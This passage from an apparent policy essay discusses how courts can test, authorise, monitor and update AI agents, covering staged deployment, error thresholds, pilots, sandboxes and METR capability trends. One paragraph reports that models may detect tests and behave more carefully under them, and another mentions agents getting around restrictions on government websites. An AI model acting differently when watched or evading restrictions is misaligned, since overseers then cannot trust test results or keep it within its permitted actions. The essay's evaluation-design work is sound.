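| Shadow running | Processes live cases alongside staff, with no effect on them | It meets the same limits on live cases of each type for a set period | An error rate above the limit in any type of case |
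| Supervised use | Prepares outputs that staff check and release | Reviewers catch enough planted errors, and staff deal with hand-overs on time | Reviewers start missing errors, or hand-overs pile up |
| Limited authority | Completes certain steps itself, while staff check a sample | Nothing further: each additional task starts at the first stage | One serious error, or a relevant change in the law |

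A finished file usually contains the ruling, so before using one in a closed test, the court has to cut it off at the point where staff first acted on it. Otherwise the agent may find the ruling in the file.

In shadow running, the court compares the agent's unused outputs with what staff decided in the same cases. This tests the agent on the current caseload, including the illegible letters that test sets tend to lack. It can take fairly little staff time, though managers will be tempted to skip it because it saves none. Suppose that on 1,000 live files the clerks make errors in 2% and the agent in 1%, and the errors rarely coincide. They will disagree on about 30 files. At 20 minutes each, a senior clerk can settle who was right in ten hours, while marking every file would take 333. This method misses files where the clerk and the agent made the same mistake, perhaps because both relied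 on a misleading invoice, so the senior clerk should also mark a random sample of the files on which the clerk and the agent agreed.

Shadow running can't show how people respond to the agent, because no debtor receives its orders and no clerk reads its drafts before deciding. Supervised use is the first stage where the court can also test the human review, for instance by hiding the draft from the clerk in a random share of cases.

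Limited authority suits few tasks. Moving a first hearing when both sides have agreed is a good candidate, because mistakes are usually noticed quickly and staff can reverse them. An agent that drafts orders for payment could reasonably stay in supervised use permanently.

The conditions for suspending an agent need numbers too. Suppose clerks check 800 drafts a month and the error limit is 1%. An agent exactly at the limit would produce 14 or more errors in about one month in thirty, while an agent with a 3% error rate would do so almost every month. Suspending the agent at 14 errors in a month would catch a serious decline within weeks and seldom suspend an agent that is within the limit. But a court can suspend an agent only if somebody still knows how to do the work. If staff handle a tenth of the cases throughout, they stay in practice, and the court can keep comparing their error rate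 with the agent's.

### What courts have tried so far

Scottish Legal News reports that the judges of England and Wales began with lower-risk uses in controlled settings. According to their position statement, which Rose quotes, the pilots tested how useful the tools were, how reliable their outputs were, how much human checking the outputs needed, how to handle sensitive material and which safeguards live use would require. A court needs answers to those questions before it moves to supervised use. The press accounts of the statement give no error rates or checking times, so another court can't use the results to set its own limits.

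A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, decides what comes next. Legal Cheek quotes the statement as calling the group the "sole route" for overseeing development, pilots and deployment. The group examines legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection questions before any new product or use goes ahead, and people can raise concerns with it. Approved tools must have web access switched off, so an agent couldn't take a debtor's address from a debt collector's website.

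A single route stops vendors from selling directly to a keen judge and lets one body see every tool in use, but it could become a bottleneck. Because the body's chair also leads the judges' adoption of AI, someone with no stake in that project should measure the error rates.

*UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026) describes a parallel British government programme, which plans to introduce AI legal assistants in the Crown Court, where serious crimes are tried, after testing them in controlled settings. A separate system would help judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. If this software overlooks a case, a defendant may spend longer in custody, so the judges' steering group has good reason to examine it too, even though its work seems administrative. The Crown Court backlog passed 80,000 cases this year, which puts pressure on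 everyone to shorten the testing.

Los Angeles shows how easily a court can blur the stages. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reported that about six civil judges had started using Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions (formal requests to the court) and drafts tentative rulings. Officials said that judges had to review and edit a draft before adopting it, which would be supervised use. But in May, the court told CalMatters, for *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), that it was testing the tool only on motions judges had already decided, away from live cases, and was months if not years from implementing such a tool. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing it, told Wu that she uses it to research California law and uses AI to help draft rulings once she has decided a case.

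Litigants need no notice of a closed test, but in supervised use a draft could influence the ruling in their case. The Los Angeles court refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the testing. The company tests its product for accuracy and bias but had not yet published results, and officials wouldn't detail the criteria for extending the tool to criminal and family cases.

The contract, worth roughly $314,000, already allows for that extension. It permits testing on live cases and lists two kinds of criminal motion: requests to exclude evidence and challenges by people already convicted. Judges at a court lunch heard that the tool might one day assess claims of racial bias in convictions. The court told CalMatters that nothing of the kind had begun. But officials signed the contract before anyone had results from the civil motions, so it would let the court extend the tool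 without the results that ought to decide whether it goes further.

Testing on decided motions keeps litigants safe, but it can't settle the main objection to the tool. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling strongly influences a judge who hasn't yet taken a position. To test this, the court would have to compare judges who see a draft first with judges who don't. Florida's 14th Circuit Court is testing tools on both old and active cases. Its chief judge told Wu that the early results were "very positive" but gave no figures.

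### Practice environments and regulatory sandboxes

Some schemes prepare people or products before any of these stages. The National Center for State Courts has a practice environment where American judges and court staff can try generative AI away from their own cases. It is a good place to learn how confident a model's wrong answers can sound. But it trains reviewers and isn't set up to measure the error rate of a particular agent.

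Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes that the judiciary run its own secure sandbox for testing the most advanced models, because the AI products now offered to judges are unsatisfactory. Judges could test a model on sealed files without sending them to a vendor, and could compare suppliers before signing a contract. The sandbox would need a permanent technical team, which most single courts couldn't afford, so a national or state judiciary would have to provide it.

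The EU's regulatory sandboxes mainly serve developers. Article 57 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one. A developer tests a system there for a limited time under a plan agreed with the supervisor, then receives a report that can help show that the system complies. A developer that follows the plan and the supervisor's guidance in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act, but remains liable for harm to others.

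Member states originally had until August 2026 to set up sandboxes, but Pala (2026) reports that the June 2026 amendment gave them another year. The new deadline, 2 August 2027, is only four months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to court software, so a vendor that spent six months in a sandbox opening that day would finish after the duties had begun. A general supervisor also has no automatic access to court files and no say over how judges work. A court buying a sandbox-tested product would still have to test it on its own cases.

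### How quickly the software changes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

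If a regulator takes 18 months to make a rule, the length of tasks the best models can manage will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could manage one-hour tasks when drafting began, its successors would manage 32-hour tasks, about four working days, by the time the rule applied.

The rate has changed. METR (2026) earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give a sixfold increase in 18 months. A regulator who planned on that estimate would have underestimated the increase by a factor of more than five. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves were less certain. If the 3.6-month estimate were off by 10% in either direction, the increase over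 18 months would be between 23-fold and 47-fold.

### Why the trend may not carry over to judging

A model's time horizon at 50% success, the length of task it can complete about half the time, is almost irrelevant to a court with a 1% error limit. Marcus makes this point about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and notes that the chart covers only software. At the time, the chart's best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of about sixteen hours at 50% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for the same model at 80%.

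METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Those two points lie on a simple version of it, in which the odds of success are 16 divided by the task's length in hours. The odds are 1 to 1 at sixteen hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at four. Success 99% of the time requires odds of 99 to 1, which this formula gives at 16/99 of an hour, or just under ten minutes. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has tested the models at that level. If the curve kept its shape, the ten minutes would double as fast as the sixteen hours and reach about five hours after 18 months. Reliability may not keep pace, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved only slightly while their accuracy rose a great deal.

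Court work also differs from the tasks in the benchmark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledged between its original tasks and real ones. A program could score every task, the model didn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks penalized mistakes. In court, a landlord's lawyer may try to mislead the agent, and a tenant may lose her home because of a mistake.

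Figures from inside AI companies suggest that progress on real work is much slower. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Projections from METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The company figures come from research tasks, some of them vaguely specified, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for that. But litigants' requests are often vague too, so the company data may be a better guide for courts than METR's trend.

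METR's latest report also includes a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is closer to a judge's work than writing code is. But models are improving on judgment tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while the previous year's models were "clearly below" it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve on them.

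Regulators should expect fast progress on court tasks with checkable answers, such as calculating a deadline. Within a few generations, the models that Posner and Saran tested went from following the law in half of their decisions to following it in all of them. Nobody has measured a similar trend for judgments such as whether a tenant's excuse is good enough or how to weigh two witnesses. To measure one, a court would have to give each new model the same set of marked case files and record the scores.

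### Other ways a test goes out of date

A supplier can change the model behind a product without telling the court. Learned Hand's tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so three other companies can alter its behaviour. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a larger legal technology company, has bought Learned Hand. A court can write a fixed model version into its contract, but developers eventually withdraw old versions. It is more practical to log the exact version with every output and to run the same fifty files through the agent each week. If the answers change and nobody has announced an update, the court should find out why before the agent drafts anything else.

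Tests can also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve most of it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved so many of the hardest tasks. This is less of a problem for a court, which wants its agent to get nearly every file right. But a perfect score doesn't show which of two agents is better at unusual cases, or whether either could safely take on a harder task. To find out, the court needs a second set of difficult files, kept separate from the random sample so that the error rate still describes the ordinary caseload.

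The reasoning of recent models sometimes includes a comment that a situation looks like a test. If such a model is more careful when it detects a test, its error rate will be higher in live cases than in the test. Invented names and round sums make a test file easy to detect, so real files are better. The court can also compare the agent's results in the closed test with those in shadow running. If the agent does clearly worse on live cases of the same type, it may have detected the test, or the caseload may have changed. Either way, the test result no longer supports the authorisation.

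AI itself is probably changing the caseload. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, told the Los Angeles Times that chatbots are leading more people to bring civil cases without a lawyer. Klapper sells a tool for handling the extra paperwork, but the effect is plausible. A court that tested its agent in 2024 on short, handwritten replies may now receive six typed pages of confident legal argument, some of it invented. A change in the law can be even more sudden. If a court strikes down a standard contract term, an agent that has drafted orders correctly for a year may be wrong the next morning in every case involving that term.

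### Keeping the authorisation current

Regulators have several ways to keep an authorisation up to date. All of them take staff time, and each can fail in a different way.

The simplest way to make a court review an agent's authorisation is to give it an expiry date. The review then happens even if nobody has complained, and the vendor has to show that the agent should stay in use. But a fixed period doesn't match the speed of change. At METR's current rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, while a tool that only extracts names from forms may need no attention for longer than that. Expiry can also become a formality. If the court has moved its clerks to other work, letting the authorisation lapse would create a backlog, so renewal is automatic in practice unless the court plans the staffing for a refusal before the renewal date.

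Retesting after every model change is stricter and takes more staff time. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every three months, and the court uses the 1,049-file test that permits five errors. At 20 minutes a file, four tests a year would take about 1,400 hours, most of a clerk's working year. Stored answers reduce this work, since a program can compare sums and names with answers that staff marked earlier, but each test should still include some fresh files. The work also encourages courts to stay on an old model and keep its known mistakes, even if a newer version makes fewer.

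Since 2022, Congress has allowed the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical AI product. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A similar plan for a court's agent might allow the vendor to replace the model with a newer version if the agent meets the same error limits on fresh files, completes two weeks of shadow running and can be switched back to the old version within an hour. New tools and new types of case would still need full approval.

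This would save a court most of the paperwork, but the medical model doesn't fully fit courts. Medical device makers generally know what they intend to change, whereas a court's vendor often builds on another company's model and learns of changes when its own customers do. Doctors can also check many results later, for example with a biopsy, but a court may never learn that its order named the wrong person. A vague plan would be worse than none, because it would approve in advance changes that nobody had described. The court should therefore audit a sample of the changes made under the plan, and withdraw the plan if any fell outside it.

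Incident registers record errors and near misses so that one court's discovery can protect others. They cost little and can reveal patterns that a single court would miss, such as the same misread interest box in five towns. But a register includes only errors that somebody noticed and was willing to report. One researcher's public list has nearly 90 cases of AI mistakes in California's courts since August 2024, according to CalMatters, and most cases on the full list involve lawyers or litigants. Judges' own mistakes may be rarer, or people may be slower to report them, so a low count doesn't justify widening an authorisation. A register is most useful if each entry obliges every court using the same version of an agent to check its own files for the same fault within a fixed number of days.

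The regulator can also define the boundary by task or by measured capability. A task boundary, such as "draft orders for payment up to €5,000", is easy for litigants and staff to understand and keeps its meaning when the software changes, but it does not adjust when the agent improves or gets worse. A capability boundary admits any agent that passes a stated test. It adjusts automatically and treats suppliers equally, but it is only as good as the test, and judgment-heavy work has no reliable test.

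The two can work together if the regulator lists the tasks and allows any agent that passes a task's test to do that task. Measured capability could also serve as a warning. An agent that can complete much longer tasks than its predecessor may find more ways around a restriction, as Anthropic's models did on government websites. A large jump in general ability should therefore prompt a review of the agent's permissions, even if its error rate on court files hasn't changed.

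### How rulemakers have coped

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list of high-risk uses in Annex III needs changing. Under Article 7, the Commission can then add, modify or remove uses without new legislation, although the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months. Any added use must fall within the eight areas already listed. This procedure is quick by the standards of European legislation, but it covers the classification of uses and doesn't involve checking whether a particular product still works.

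The Act's timetable has worked less well. The high-risk duties for systems such as court software were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the June amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The postponement spares courts from complying with duties that nobody has yet explained in detail. But the logging, oversight and suspension duties won't apply to court software for another 16 months. A court can adopt those duties voluntarily, and it already has most of what it needs to do so.

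The US federal judiciary has been trying to write rules for AI. One proposal, published for comment in August 2025, would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses. Overley (2026) reports that the effort has run into worries about burdening lawyers, disagreement over how to define AI, and the difficulty of making rules as fast as the technology changes. By early November, officials were close to shelving it. The evidence proposal covers what the parties bring to court, so adopting it would have had little effect on the software judges themselves use.

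Definitions become outdated quickly, which is a good reason to write rules that don't depend on them. "No order leaves the court until someone has matched all the post to a case" will still make sense after the technology changes. California has avoided part of the problem by delegating. Its Judicial Council required each court to adopt a policy before using generative AI, and CalMatters found that most of the state's trial courts now have one. But the policies are uneven. Those in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only if AI wrote the whole document, so a judge who edits one sentence of an AI draft may have nothing to disclose.

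Guidance is the quickest to revise. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version only six months old, and the position statement followed a year later. The judges of England and Wales can work this quickly because they consult mainly themselves and their guidance has little legal force. A litigant therefore has little recourse if a judge ignores it. For this reason, the binding part of the boundary needs to be short and slow to change, and should cover mainly the reserved decisions and the rights to notice and challenge. Error limits, test files and approved versions belong in a document that a judicial body can revise in weeks.

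### When the boundary is too wide or too narrow

An update can make an agent's existing boundary too wide. Suppose an agent drafts payment orders and hands over any file that contains a reply from the debtor. After an update, it makes fewer arithmetic errors but starts treating a debtor's note saying "I've moved" as a change of address rather than a reply. The few debtors who write such notes lose their chance to be heard, yet a monthly report would show an improvement because the overall error rate has fallen. Only a separate count of missed replies would reveal the problem. The regulator can reduce the risk by using fixed checks to identify replies, so that a model update can't change what counts as one.

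A boundary can also become too narrow when the assumptions behind a rule stop being true. Suppose a rule requires a clerk to check every draft, and clerks catch two-thirds of the agent's errors but also spoil 0.3% of correct drafts by changing something that was right, as some of the Los Angeles law students did.

| 10,000 drafts | Agent's errors | Errors the clerks miss | Errors the clerks add | Errors after review |
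|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, 3% error rate | 300 | 100 | 29 | 129 |
| Newer agent, 0.1% error rate | 10 | 3 | 30 | 33 |

Review removes 171 errors with the older agent but adds 23 with the newer one. The same rule now makes the orders slightly worse, and the clerks still spend hundreds of hours on review.

This doesn't justify abolishing review, because the clerk's signature also gives the debtor a named person who answers for the order, and the figures count only errors visible in the draft. It would be better to move the clerks' time to tasks the agent can't help with, such as matching the post, confirming addresses and telephoning people who have received several orders. Staff could then check a random sample of drafts, plus any that the software flags. Before making the change, the court would need about 3,000 error-free files as evidence that the newer agent's error rate is 0.1%.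 It should also decide in advance what result would bring back the full checks.

Vendors and administrators with backlogs will always ask for a wider boundary. People harmed by a boundary that is too wide often don't know that software was involved, and people kept waiting because it is too narrow don't know that a better tool exists. To make both harms visible, a court could publish at each review the agent's error rate for each serious kind of error and the waiting times for tasks the agent may not perform. A named official should be able to narrow the boundary the same day, because the cases go back to staff, provided the court has kept enough staff to handle them. A new task should go through a closed test before the court adds it, however well the agent has done on its existing tasks.
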